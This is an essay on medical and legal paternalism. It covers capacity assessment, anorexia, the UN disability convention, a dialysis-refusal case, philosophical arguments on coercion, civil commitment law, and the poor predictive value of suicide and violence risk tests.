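In *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, Pugh (2024) imagines a patient, Joe, who needs safe, simple surgery for an early cancer. Under the sliding scale, Joe might be judged competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it. The philosopher Mark Wicclair found this kind of result odd, because a patient has to understand and compare the same two outcomes whichever he chooses. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected in 1990 that the point of finding a patient competent is to let him decide either way. In their view, the scale confuses a patient's ability to decide with whether others should accept his decision.

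One defender, Brock, argued that accepting and refusing involve different reasoning, and so count as different decisions. This is not very convincing, since Joe may not know which he will choose until he has finished reasoning. Another defender, Ian Wilks, offered the analogy of a moderately skilled acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. In 2016 Rob Lawlor used this analogy to argue that removing the net raises the level of skill the acrobat needs but doesn't change the skill he has.

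Neil Pickering and two colleagues criticized Lawlor's argument in 2022 because they thought the acrobat example confused competence with safety. They accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that a harder decision might require more ability, but difficulty and risk often don't match. Choosing between two similar pensions can be hard even if little depends on it, while choosing whether to step in front of a train is easy. So they saw no rational way to work out how much ability a decision requires from how risky it is. When Gray defended the scale, they repeated the objection in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (2022).

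*A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (Douglas, 2022) offered a compromise. It distinguished the ability a person needs to decide autonomously from the test doctors use to detect that ability. The ability needed may not depend on risk. But any test makes mistakes, and doctors can choose which kind to make more often. If Joe lacks capacity and they wrongly accept his refusal, he loses an operation that would probably have helped him, whereas if they wrongly accept his consent, he still gets it. Douglas concluded that the test for refusing could reasonably be harder to pass than the test for consenting.

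Let *p* be the probability that Joe has capacity, *A* the harm of overriding him if he does, and *H* the harm of leaving him untreated if he does not. The expected harm is *pA* if doctors override him and (1 − *p*)*H* if they accept his refusal, so overriding does less expected harm when *p* is below *H*/(*H* + *A*). That threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 75% if *H* is three times *A*. In the second case, on this argument, doctors would operate on Joe against his will even if he was 70% likely to have capacity.

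Pugh objects that Douglas overlooks how *A* can also increase when a decision has grave consequences. Forcing surgery on a man who was able to refuse it is a serious wrong, and such a decision may also matter more to how he wants to live. If both quantities triple, the threshold does not change. Pugh also rejects the idea that protecting someone's welfare should take priority over respecting a choice they were able to make.

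Pugh would keep one threshold for capacity and demand better evidence when more is at stake. In an example he adapts from official guidance, an old man in hospital with a broken leg refuses to return to his care home and seems confused and depressed. Staff could ask a specialist whether he is depressed, and ask his daughter what he has said about the home before. Either answer might count for or against his capacity. Raising the threshold would mean that fewer people are wrongly judged capable but more are wrongly judged incapable, while a better assessment can reduce both mistakes. Thorough assessments also take time and may distress the patient, so Pugh would not require them for every small decision.

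This resolves most of what was odd about Joe's case. His refusal prompts a closer look at his ability to decide, which his consent might not do. But if he turns out to be unable to weigh the options, he cannot validly consent either, and someone else has to decide about the operation for him.

Pugh's proposal doesn't cover cases where the evidence is still unclear at the end. Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, defend the sliding scale for cases in this zone of uncertainty. They argue that a fixed threshold in the middle of the zone leads to more errors than one that moves with risk, both by wrongly overriding capable people in low-risk decisions and by leaving incapable people unprotected in high-risk ones. This seems right, but it supports a higher threshold for risky decisions only if *H* grows faster than *A*, and whoever sets the threshold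 should have to argue that it does.

English judges once endorsed the scale. In *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson said that a more serious decision requires a greater capacity. But Shipsides and colleagues argue that the 2005 Act contains no such rule. A court must decide on the balance of probabilities whether someone lacks capacity, which is a threshold of 50% in the arithmetic above. Some lawyers had assumed courts would want stronger proof when the consequences were grave. In a 2008 child-protection case, Lady Hale rejected that idea for care proceedings, and Shipsides and colleagues think her reasoning applies to capacity too. Risk can still affect how much information a person has to understand and how much effort goes into the assessment.

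Gifts are an exception. In *Re Beaney* (1978), an English judge held that a person needs little understanding to make a trivial gift, but as much as he would need to make a will if he is giving away his only valuable asset. Under that rule, the manic man might be able to give the stranger £50 this afternoon but not everything he owns.

### Reasoning well from an illness's values

Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people eat dangerously little, and tested them with the MacCAT-T. The women scored about as well as healthy people. Yet most intended to keep losing weight, and they said being thin mattered more to them than family, friends, work or even life. One said she didn't want to die but didn't mind dying, and that the main thing was to lose weight.

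If a woman with anorexia values thinness more than survival, it is logical for her to refuse food. Tan and colleagues called such values "pathological values" and suggested that they might undermine her capacity to decide because the disorder produces them. They contrasted them with the values of a Jehovah's Witness, which are equally unusual but don't come from a disorder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises three problems with this suggestion. First, showing that an illness caused a value does not show how that value damages decision-making. Second, if the value removes capacity by itself and everyone with anorexia has it, the diagnosis alone would remove capacity. Third, since doctors diagnose anorexia partly by the desire for thinness, saying that anorexia causes the desire comes close to saying that the desire causes itself.

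Culver and Gert considered the choice itself as well as the reasoning behind it. In their example, a severely depressed woman refuses electroconvulsive therapy because it terrifies her, even though it has helped her before. Her refusal fits what she now cares about most, but they thought doctors should challenge it if most reasonable people would find it irrational. That standard is hard to apply to someone on dialysis who would rather die than continue, because reasonable people disagree about how much suffering is too much.

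In later work on anorexia, Tony Hope and colleagues doubted that these patients always hold the values they state. A woman may feel fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. When a doctor asks why she refuses food, "I would rather risk death than gain weight" may be the only answer that makes sense of her behavior. She may have made up this preference during the conversation. If so, an assessor who asks only whether her choice follows from her stated values would judge her able to decide because of a value she does not hold.

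The psychiatrist Scott Kim has proposed asking whether the values behind a decision are out of character and, if so, whether they appeared with the illness. This works well for the manic man, whose episode began recently and whose partner remembers him before it, but less well for many people with anorexia. Isis Elzakkers and colleagues studied 70 women whose average age was 27.3 and whose average length of illness was 8.6 years. Many of them probably fell ill before they had settled adult values to compare with their present ones.

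The same study is evidence against treating everyone with anorexia as incapable. According to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, clinicians judged that 46 of the women had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T gave almost the same totals, 43 and 25. However, the two methods may not have picked out the same women, and both could miss the problem that Tan described. *First, do no harm* argues that patients with anorexia can often list the risks of a treatment and its alternatives without appreciating that these apply to them.

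English judges have tended to look at control as well as values. *Problems of Control* describes a ruling that a patient known as W could not refuse treatment because her anorexia created a compulsion to refuse it. In 2012, a judge found that a woman known as E lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other thought. He authorised doctors to feed her against her will, but acknowledged a catch-22, in which a patient's refusal to eat can be taken as proof that she is unable to decide about eating. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the same criticism from people with experience of the illness, who say that assessors reason in a circle by presuming incapacity from the anorexia itself.

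An assessor can partly avoid the circle by finding out whether the patient wants to eat. Some of Tan's participants said they had great difficulty eating or accepting treatment even when they wanted to. A woman like this resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and feeding her may serve a goal she recognises as her own. If another patient has valued thinness above her health for years and does not wish she felt otherwise, the case for finding her incapable depends on the disputed claim about pathological values.

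Finding that a person lacks capacity does not automatically lead to force. In 2014 the Court of Protection, which decides such cases in England and Wales, heard the case of a woman known as X, who had anorexia and severe liver disease from drinking. The judge found that she could make decisions about alcohol but not about treatment for her anorexia. He still ruled that compulsory feeding would not be in her best interests.

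### The case for abolishing the test

The United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants governments to stop using capacity tests to take decisions away from people. Article 12 of the Convention guarantees disabled people equal legal capacity, meaning the standing to hold rights and make decisions that others must recognise. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee argued that a lack of mental capacity can never justify removing that standing.

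The committee objected to testing a person's abilities because assessors apply the tests mainly to disabled people, although others also make foolish decisions. It also objected that assessors assume they can know how another person's mind works, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

The first objection applies more clearly to England's test than to Ontario's, because only England's requires an impairment of the mind or brain. But removing that requirement would not fully answer the objection if doctors still tested mainly psychiatric patients. On the second objection, the high kappa values show that trained assessors can reach the same verdict, but they could all be making the same mistake.

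The committee proposed replacing substitute decisions with supported ones. A person might choose a friend to explain documents, a peer who has had the same illness, or someone who can interpret unusual ways of communicating. He might also plan for a crisis. He would be free to refuse support, and the state would have to protect him from undue influence. If nobody can work out what he wants, despite serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences, not on their own view of his interests. Peru moved in this direction in 2018, when it largely abolished guardianship for adults with disabilities.

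Critics think the committee went much too far. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that a complete ban on substitute decisions would threaten other rights, including the rights to health and life, because some people would go without treatment they needed. Appelbaum, who helped design the MacCAT-T, made a similar argument in 2019. Critics also doubt that supporting someone's decision always differs from making it for them. A supporter who interprets the wishes of someone in a coma is in effect making the decision, and calling this support may make the decision harder to challenge.

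The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed a middle position. He noted that the Convention asks governments to respect a person's "will and preferences", which can conflict. By "will" he meant someone's deeper and more lasting commitments, and by "preferences" what the person wants at the moment. Szmukler thought that when they conflict, others may sometimes override a preference to give effect to the will. This distinction resembles the one between considered and stated goals and has the same weakness, that someone else may have to say what the person's will is.

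The two positions would treat the manic man differently. He is saying clearly what he wants, so the committee's rule for people whose wishes nobody can discover does not apply to him. Under the committee's approach, a supporter could go through the stranger's accounts with him and check whether the stranger was pressuring him. If he still wanted to give away his own half, nobody could use his mania as a reason to stop him. Szmukler's position would let others hold the money if there was good evidence that the man was committed to keeping the house.

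The committee's approach would still permit protections that apply to everyone. For example, a bank could hold every large payment to a new recipient for several days without assessing any customer's ability to decide. That might give the man time to recover some of his judgement, though many manic episodes last much longer.

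## Deciding whether a capable person may ever be overridden

If an assessor finds that the man has the capacity to give away his own half of the savings, a soft paternalist has to let him, unless something else made the choice involuntary, such as a threat from the stranger. A hard paternalist may still stop him if the harm is bad enough. The two also reach opposite conclusions when a capable patient refuses life-saving treatment.

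### C and the dialysis machine

In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald had to decide whether a woman, C, could refuse dialysis. By her own account and her daughters', C had lived for her looks, men, possessions and the high life. Over the previous year she had developed breast cancer and lost a long relationship, her business and her home. In September 2015 she took an overdose that damaged her liver and kidneys.

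C's liver specialist thought her kidneys had an 85 to 95% chance of recovering, but that this would fall below 20% if they had not recovered within three months. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. Two psychiatrists thought she could not use or weigh the evidence that she was likely to get better. A third thought she could, but the judge found serious shortcomings in his report.

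MacDonald decided that C had capacity, though he called the case finely balanced. Her doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the two psychiatrists assumed, so some of her pessimism fairly reflected what the doctors had told her. At other times she accepted that she might recover and said she did not want to. MacDonald distinguished a person who cannot weigh a fact from one who weighs it and gives it no weight. Once he had found that C could weigh her prognosis, he had no power to ask whether dialysis would be good for her. According to the case summary *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another*, C had died by April 2016.

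The judgment applies a long-standing rule. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson endorsed a sliding scale for capacity and said that a capable patient may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". But a legal rule can be wrong, and some people who apply such rules disagree with this one. Most of the Japanese review-board members who thought the patient with anorexia had capacity would still have overridden the refusal.

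### Mill's two reasons

Mill gave two main reasons against overriding people for their own good. One is that each person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, while outsiders have to rely on general assumptions that may be false or may not fit him. Mill concluded that outsiders who interfere will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

This is more convincing about some things than others. C knew better than any doctor how much she minded pain, ageing and being poor, but her doctors knew more about kidneys. The conclusion is also only that interference will probably go wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin points out that if people could reliably identify the exceptions, and acting on them did no further damage, someone who cares only about results should allow paternalism in those cases. If nobody can identify them,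 they should support a complete ban.

Mill's other reason is that choosing is valuable in itself. People develop judgement and character by making choices, and Mill wrote that a man's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode". If Mill is right, overriding a person deprives him of something valuable even when it gets him a better result.

If choosing is one good among several, a large enough gain in health could still outweigh a small loss of choice. A hard paternalist could even use Mill's reason to argue against C's refusal, since a few months of forced dialysis might give her decades in which to make choices. An opponent of paternalism has to explain why nobody may make that trade for her.

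### Sovereignty over one's own life

Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that nobody may override a competent adult's voluntary choices about her own life, however much good it would do her. He compared her to an independent country, which has authority over what happens inside its borders. A better-run neighbour may not invade it just to improve its schools. In the same way, Feinberg thought, an adult has authority over her own body, privacy, property and major life decisions. He did not consider this authority part of her welfare, so he thought others may not weigh it against her welfare.

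The argument covers C's case completely. MacDonald used the same language, calling C sovereign over her own body and mind. The argument's weakness is that it protects trivial choices as absolutely as important ones. Fastening a seat belt takes a driver two seconds and may save his life, yet Feinberg's principle forbids a law requiring it if nobody else has a stake in his safety. Dworkin mentions a possible defence of such laws, which is that we might all reasonably agree to them in advance because we know how readily we discount future benefits. But few people would agree in advance to let doctors sedate them for dialysis whenever the doctors disliked their reasons for refusing.

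A second difficulty is that sovereignty protects only voluntary choices, and someone has to decide how voluntary a choice must be. Feinberg let the standard rise with the size and permanence of the harm. As with the sliding scale for capacity, an assessor who dislikes a decision can keep raising the standard. MacDonald worried that one of the psychiatrists had done this to C by looking for a "balanced, nuanced" decision, which many capable people never make.

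### The insult

Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), and Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), located the wrong in the attitude behind an override. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Someone who overrides a capable adult for her own good assumes that his judgement about her affairs is better than hers.
2. Capable adults are entitled to have others treat them as equals in running their own lives.
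3. Therefore the override wrongs her, even if she ends up better off.

Shiffrin's account of paternalism is broader than Quong's. She thinks one person can treat another paternalistically without aiming at the other person's good, as long as he substitutes his judgement for hers on a matter that is hers to control. Quong requires a negative judgement about the person's ability to advance her own interests, and he thinks acting on that judgement is wrong in most cases, but not all.

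The argument explains why people can resent an override that did them no harm. A woman whose brother secretly cancels her booking for a dangerous climb has a complaint even if an avalanche then closes the mountain. But the assumption in the first premise may be both true and quite limited. If she has misjudged avalanche risk three times, her brother can think her a poor judge of snow without thinking her a lesser person. He owes her the chance to hear his doubts and answer them.

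The objection also has less force against general rules. A legislator who votes for compulsory seat belts has to wear one too, and may have voted for the law because she knows she would forget, so she is not ranking her own judgement above anyone else's. The insult would be worst in C's case, because doctors who forced dialysis on her would have been singling her out.

Kantian philosophers make the related charge that paternalism treats a person as a mere means to her own good. Dworkin notes that many of them forbid lying or using force even to stop someone from harming others. That prohibition is hard to accept, but one can reject it and still oppose using force on people for their own good.

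### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argued that opponents of paternalism have too high an opinion of human reasoning. Her book opens with the complaint that Americans weigh too much, owe too much and save too little. They have heard all this many times, and hearing it again will not help. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her as saying that we are "intractably irrational" and that care and introspection cannot put this right. Her argument is roughly as follows:

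1. People have goals of their own, such as staying healthy and having enough money in old age.
2. They make predictable mistakes in pursuing those goals, and neither advice nor willpower reliably corrects them.
3. For some choices, coercion would bring people closer to their own goals, at an acceptable cost.
4. Therefore the government may use coercion for those choices.

This is hard paternalism, because it applies to ordinary competent adults who know the facts. Correcting a predictable error would count as soft paternalism if the error made the choice less than fully voluntary. But if ordinary weakness of will were enough to make a choice involuntary, hardly any choice would be voluntary, and soft paternalism would protect people from very little interference.

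A common reply to Conly, which *Against Paternalism* makes from a libertarian point of view, is that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as their welfare. This describes the disagreement fairly but doesn't show that she is wrong. She thinks autonomy is worth less than its defenders suppose, and someone who keeps trying and failing to quit smoking may agree with her.

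A better objection starts from the argument's assumption that the government should take people's goals as given and correct only the means. *Against autonomy* (2014), a review in *Contemporary Political Theory*, calls this "means-only paternalism". In Dworkin's terms, it is weak paternalism. It supports making a driver wear a seat belt if he cares more about safety than convenience, but not making a motorcyclist wear a helmet if he cares more about feeling the wind in his hair than about safety.

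But a law usually applies to both kinds of person. Suppose a town has 100 smokers, of whom 80 wish they could stop and 20 would smoke even after the most careful reflection. A ban on cigarettes helps the 80 reach their own goal but overrules the other 20 about what matters in life. Conly's argument can justify the ban for the 80. To justify it for the 20, she would need a further premise, such as that some people may have to give up their goals so that others can achieve theirs. That might be true, but it concerns how to share burdens between people rather than anyone's mistakes.

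People can also obscure the difference between means and ends by redescribing the goal in broader terms. Almost everyone wants to be happy, so if "happiness" counts as the end, every decision becomes a choice of means and any override can pass as a correction. The description has to be specific enough for the person to recognise the goal as her own. A helper who claims, in Ben-Moshe's terms, that an end is mistaken by the person's own standards needs evidence of those standards from the person's life.

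C's life gives such evidence, and it supports her refusal. One daughter said C had talked for years of wanting to "go out with a bang" and had always been firm that she would not let herself grow old. If her only reason had been a fear of permanent dialysis, refusing would have been a poor means to her end, because she could have tried treatment for a few more weeks and stopped if her kidneys did not recover. But she also told her family she wanted to die whether or not her kidneys recovered. Conly's argument therefore gives doctors no reason to force dialysis on her.

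Treating C by force would also have been brutal. Her kidney specialist said that if she resisted, staff would have to sedate her until she was practically unconscious, in a high-dependency unit, at least once every five days. Each time she pulled out the tube afterwards, they would have to put a new one into a large vein, even though her blood was not clotting properly. Even someone who cared only about her welfare would have to count this against treating her.

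### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill made one famous exception to his principle of not overriding informed, voluntary choices. He thought the law should not recognise a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. He argued that we leave people alone in their voluntary choices because we value their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all his later liberty, so respecting his choice would defeat the reason for leaving him alone.

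Stated so generally, the argument seems to prove too much. Death also ends a person's liberty, so Mill, it seems, should have wanted doctors to override C. This would follow from a view Dworkin describes, that we may restrict someone's autonomy now if doing so gives him more of it in the long run. His example is stopping people from taking drugs that would destroy their minds.

C's case differs from the slave's in two important ways. First, refusing to enforce a contract is a much weaker response than using force. Under Mill's rule, the man can work for his master without pay for as long as he likes, and the courts won't make him return if he leaves. The rule would not permit anyone to tie him down and sedate him. Second, enforcing the contract would prevent a person from leaving if he wanted to, perhaps for forty years, whereas C's refusal puts nobody in that position.

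Feinberg wanted to reach Mill's result without paternalism. He suggested that the state could refuse to enforce slavery contracts because it could never be sure enough that the man had agreed voluntarily, and a mistake would be terrible. This is sensible as policy, but it implies that the state should enforce the contract if the man proved his consent was voluntary. Most people would still refuse. They would probably say that nobody should have that kind of power over another person, which is a reason to restrain the master.

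Someone who signs a self-binding directive but can withdraw it whenever she is well gives up far less freedom than the slave does. The Parkinson's patient who chose mania came closer to the slave's position, which strengthens the case for asking him again with the stimulation turned down.

### When people restrict other people's choices

All these arguments depend partly on how well one adult can judge what is good for another. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested this with 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne. Each participant decided which payments a later participant, the "Chooser", could pick from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 today and €10 in six months; or €5 today and €1 in six months. Participants could remove one or two of them.

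The design ruled out most other motives for interfering. Participants earned nothing from their decisions about Choosers. They could send a message or mark an option as a bad idea, so they could give advice without removing an option. Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one could not spare them temptation.

Participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle option 11.6% and the most patient option 5.1%. About 38% of participants never removed anything, while 45% imposed some minimum level of patience. When they did remove something, they said 65% of the time that the smaller menu was better for the Chooser.

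Ambuehl and colleagues then compared two explanations for how people decide what is good for others. People who often give in to temptation might try to protect others from the same weakness, which would make the least patient participants the strictest, or people might hold others to their own ideals, which would make the most patient participants the strictest. The researchers had measured each participant's patience online several days earlier, with choices such as €8 soon or €10 later.

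Among participants who ever restricted a menu, the most patient let Choosers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, when the largest possible difference was €5. Participants who never restricted a menu showed much the same bias toward their own level of patience when they had to pick a single option for the Chooser. Unlike the others, they were unwilling to impose their opinion, but they showed no better insight into what the Chooser wanted.

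Participants also overestimated how similar other people were to themselves. Among those who restricted menus, the least patient expected Choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient expected. As a result, the most patient quarter were more likely to underestimate how often their limits would affect someone (29.5%, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter). Telling participants how people had chosen did not reduce this bias.

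They did pay some attention to the Chooser, and were stricter with Choosers who said they were impatient and often regretted it than with those who were impatient and happy. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) found something similar when the choice was between a lottery and a safe payment. People intervened over 60% less often when the Chooser fully understood the odds. But telling them which option the Chooser preferred did little to change how much their own preference influenced what they imposed. On Mill's view, their own preference should have had no influence.

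Grossmann also found a bias towards safety. The person intervening imposed the safe payment in 79.6% of cases when both people preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2% of cases when both preferred that. A doctor deciding for a patient who likes taking risks may also favour the safer option, even if the doctor likes taking risks too.

These experiments involved small sums, and the Cologne participants were students. Doctors and judges might do better, since they are trained and have to give reasons. The results also don't show that the restrictions did any harm. The most patient option in the Cologne menu paid €15 in total and the least patient paid €6, so some Choosers may have benefited from losing the least patient option. Ambuehl and colleagues took no position on whether Choosers were better or worse off.

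The results do undermine the intervener's confidence. A person who feels sure that someone else "really" wants to be careful may mostly be describing himself. This is a serious problem for Conly, whose argument requires officials or voters to work out other people's goals before correcting the means. The results also support Mill's claim about knowledge, but only as a comparison. The person may be a poor judge of his own interests, and the people who want to overrule him may be worse.

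A court or bank can allow for this by asking whether a witness's account of the person matches what the witness would choose. The best evidence in C's case came from two daughters who loved her and still said that refusing treatment was like her. By the same test, if the manic man's partner and a friend who admires risk-takers both said that he really wants to keep the house, the friend would be more convincing.

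## Estimating the harm to the person and to others

Even if the man cannot make the decision, or his plan threatens someone else, anyone who wants to stop him still has to show that the harm is bad enough. Calling him "high risk" does not show this, because the phrase combines how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how soon it would happen, and who would suffer it.

In his case the transfer could go out this afternoon, but the couple wouldn't lose the house until months later, when they could no longer pay the mortgage. Only the transfer needs to be dealt with today, and holding it is enough.

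A likelihood is hard to interpret without the period it covers. If 5% of a group will come to harm over five years, the average risk in any one month is below one in a thousand. Multiplying likelihood by severity can also mislead. A 1% chance of losing £50,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £500, but only the £50,000 loss could cause the couple to lose their home.

### Whose loss it is

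American courts trace the state's authority to confine people with mental illness to two powers. *Parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the nation", lets the state care for people who cannot care for themselves, and the police power lets it protect others.

The case for overriding a person to protect him from harm depends on his inability to decide for himself. The case for overriding him to protect others does not, since a healthy man has no more right than a manic one to give away his partner's money. This is because someone who understands a risk can consent to it for himself but not for another person.

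The bank therefore needs both justifications to hold all the savings. If it cited only the man's illness, it would have to release the whole sum when he recovered, including the half that was never his. If it cited only his partner's rights, it would have to release his own half today. The partner may also have some claim on his half because of the house, but that claim is weaker than ownership.

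### Addington and the standard of proof

For much of American history, a family could have a relative committed to a psychiatric hospital if a doctor agreed to treat him. In 1964 Washington, D.C., adopted a danger criterion, which allowed commitment only if a mentally ill person was a threat to himself or others or could not survive on his own. Many states followed. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may not simply confine a harmless person who can live safely outside, alone or with willing help. Critics of the criterion object that it can delay a sick person's treatment until he becomes dangerous.

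A court has to decide how sure it must be that a person meets the criterion. Texas had already committed Frank Addington temporarily seven times and indefinitely three times when police arrested him in December 1975 for threatening his mother. She asked for another indefinite commitment. Addington conceded that he was mentally ill, and he did not dispute evidence that he had threatened his parents and been involved in several assaults in hospital. He denied only that this made him probably dangerous. A jury found against him, and he argued on appeal that the state should have had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

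In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error. In a lawsuit about money, the claimant only has to show that his claim is more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes almost all of the risk. Burger thought the injury to Addington from a wrongful commitment would be far greater than any possible harm to the state, so it was unfair to make him bear an equal share of the risk.

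Burger nevertheless refused to require the criminal standard of proof. He argued that commitment is not a punishment, that doctors and relatives who see a patient regularly can correct a mistake, and that someone who goes without treatment for a severe illness is not wholly free either. He also doubted that psychiatry was certain enough for a state ever to prove danger beyond reasonable doubt. He chose a middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, and left states free to add the word "unequivocal", which the Texas jury had heard.

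His argument from uncertainty is odd, because if psychiatrists cannot reliably tell who is dangerous, that seems at least as good a reason to confine fewer people as to accept weaker proof. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the lower standard harms public safety and patients' health as well as their liberty.

Burger did not give a percentage, but we can calculate one with the arithmetic used earlier for Joe's surgery. If a wrongful commitment is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, a court should commit only when the state's case is more than about 91% likely to be right.

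That threshold sets only how sure the jury must be. A second threshold concerns how likely the harm must be to justify confinement. A jury could be certain that a patient has a 4% chance of attacking someone this year and still have to decide whether 4% is enough to confine him. Addington's jury had no figure for this. The judge asked whether Addington required hospitalisation "for his own welfare and protection or the protection of others". Because of the "or", the jury did not have to say which reason it relied on, so anyone reviewing the commitment later could not tell whether to ask about his safety or his mother's.

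### New criteria in England and new pressure in the United States

In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows a patient to be detained for assessment if he ought to be detained in the interests of his own health or safety, or to protect other people. The *Mental Health Act 2025* will instead require that serious harm "may be caused" to the health or safety of the patient or another person unless he is detained, and that he ought to be detained "given the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm". For longer detention, treatment must also be available, necessary to deal with the harm, and impossible to provide without detaining him.

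Under the new wording, clinicians must consider likelihood and severity separately. It sets no minimum likelihood and does not mention how soon the harm would come. Like the Texas statute, it covers harm to either the patient or other people. According to NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, "serious harm" will not be defined until the code of practice that accompanies the Act is published.

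The risk to the manic man's savings might not be enough to meet these conditions, because losing money is not obviously harm to anyone's health or safety. Doctors would have to point to something else, such as physical exhaustion or the danger of a suicidal depression after the mania. Protecting the money would need a different legal route.

The new grounds were still not in force in the summer of 2026. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the sections that took effect on 18 February, which mostly concern prisoners who need hospital treatment and offenders discharged from hospital under conditions. Two more sections, on private care providers' human rights duties and on reporting incidents, took effect on 6 April, according to *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026*. A minister's answer of 28 April, reproduced in Parallel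 Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), promised a public consultation on the code in early 2027. The UK government's *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper* gave 2027/28 as an indicative date for the detention criteria, after staff had trained on the new code and if funding was available.

Spain uses a narrower test for emergencies. *Entra en vigor este viernes la Ley que refuerza la regulación* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that a law taking effect in October 2026 allows urgent involuntary admission when the life or physical integrity of the patient or someone else is threatened. Staff must first exhaust voluntary alternatives and consult any wishes the patient recorded in advance.

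The US federal government wants to make commitment easier. President Trump's executive order of 24 July 2025, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for moving homeless people into long-term institutions through "the appropriate use of civil commitment". It directs the Attorney General to try to overturn court precedents that stand in the way, and to help states adopt "maximally flexible" commitment standards. It also tells federal departments to consider prioritizing grants to states and cities that commit people who are dangerous, or who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves.

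The American Civil Liberties Union (2025) condemned the order, saying it directs states to institutionalise people with mental health disabilities. The order has less legal force than that suggests, because states write their own commitment laws and the order must operate within existing law and available funds. Only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could remove the standard Burger set. Still, a city that wants a grant may start committing people it would otherwise have left alone.

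The order also changes the reason for confining people. It states that commitment "will restore public order", which is a different aim from caring for a man starving in a doorway or protecting the people he threatens. His presence may upset passers-by even if he hasn't harmed or endangered any of them.

### Why most of the people a good test flags are harmless

All these laws require someone to predict what a person will do. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 would commit serious violence within a year, and that a clinic's test flags 80% of those who would be violent (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who would not (its specificity).

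The test flags 8 of the 10. It also flags 20% of the other 990, which is 198 people. Only 8 of the 206 people it flags, or about 4%, would have been violent. This share is the test's positive predictive value. If a court detained everyone the test flagged, it would detain about 26 people for each one who would have been violent.

The problem is the base rate, the proportion of the group who would be violent without any intervention. The same test does much better when violence is more common:

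| People out of 1,000 who would be violent | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value | Detained for each case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 26 |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 6 |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 2 |

Even a very accurate test for suicide would be wrong about most of the people it flagged if suicide were rare in the group tested. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) quotes a calculation for a hypothetical test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group where one person in five will die by suicide, 96% of the test's positive results would be correct. In a screening of the whole US population, only 1.3% would be.

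Detaining the 206 could still be right. If detention always worked, and wrongful detention were its only harm, it would prevent 8 attacks and wrongly detain 198 people. Someone should accept that trade only if they think an attack is more than 25 times as bad as a year's wrongful detention, and the test cannot show whether they are right to think so.

### How well clinicians predict suicide and violence

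Studies of suicide prediction have found results much like those in the invented example. In 1983 Alex Pokorny published a study of 4,800 psychiatric inpatients at a veterans' hospital in Houston, 67 of whom died by suicide within five years. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 96.3% of the study's high-risk predictions were wrong, and that more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group.

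*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies that had sorted patients into higher and lower risk using at least two factors. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk patients, or about one in 18, died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The odds of suicide were almost five times as high in the high-risk group, but 44% of the suicides were among patients classed as lower risk. Newer studies predicted suicide no better than older ones. The categories may be less predictive than these figures suggest, because Large and colleagues found signs that studies with stronger results were more likely to be published.

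In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues examined 365 studies of individual risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. According to Teismann and colleagues, the analysis found that any single factor predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in 50 years. No competent clinician relies on one factor, so research on combined factors is more relevant to practice. Clinicians' overall judgement was also unreliable in another meta-analysis that the 2026 review describes. About 80% of the patients whom clinicians rated as high risk did not harm themselves after leaving hospital, and 70% of the patients who did harm themselves had been rated as no risk.

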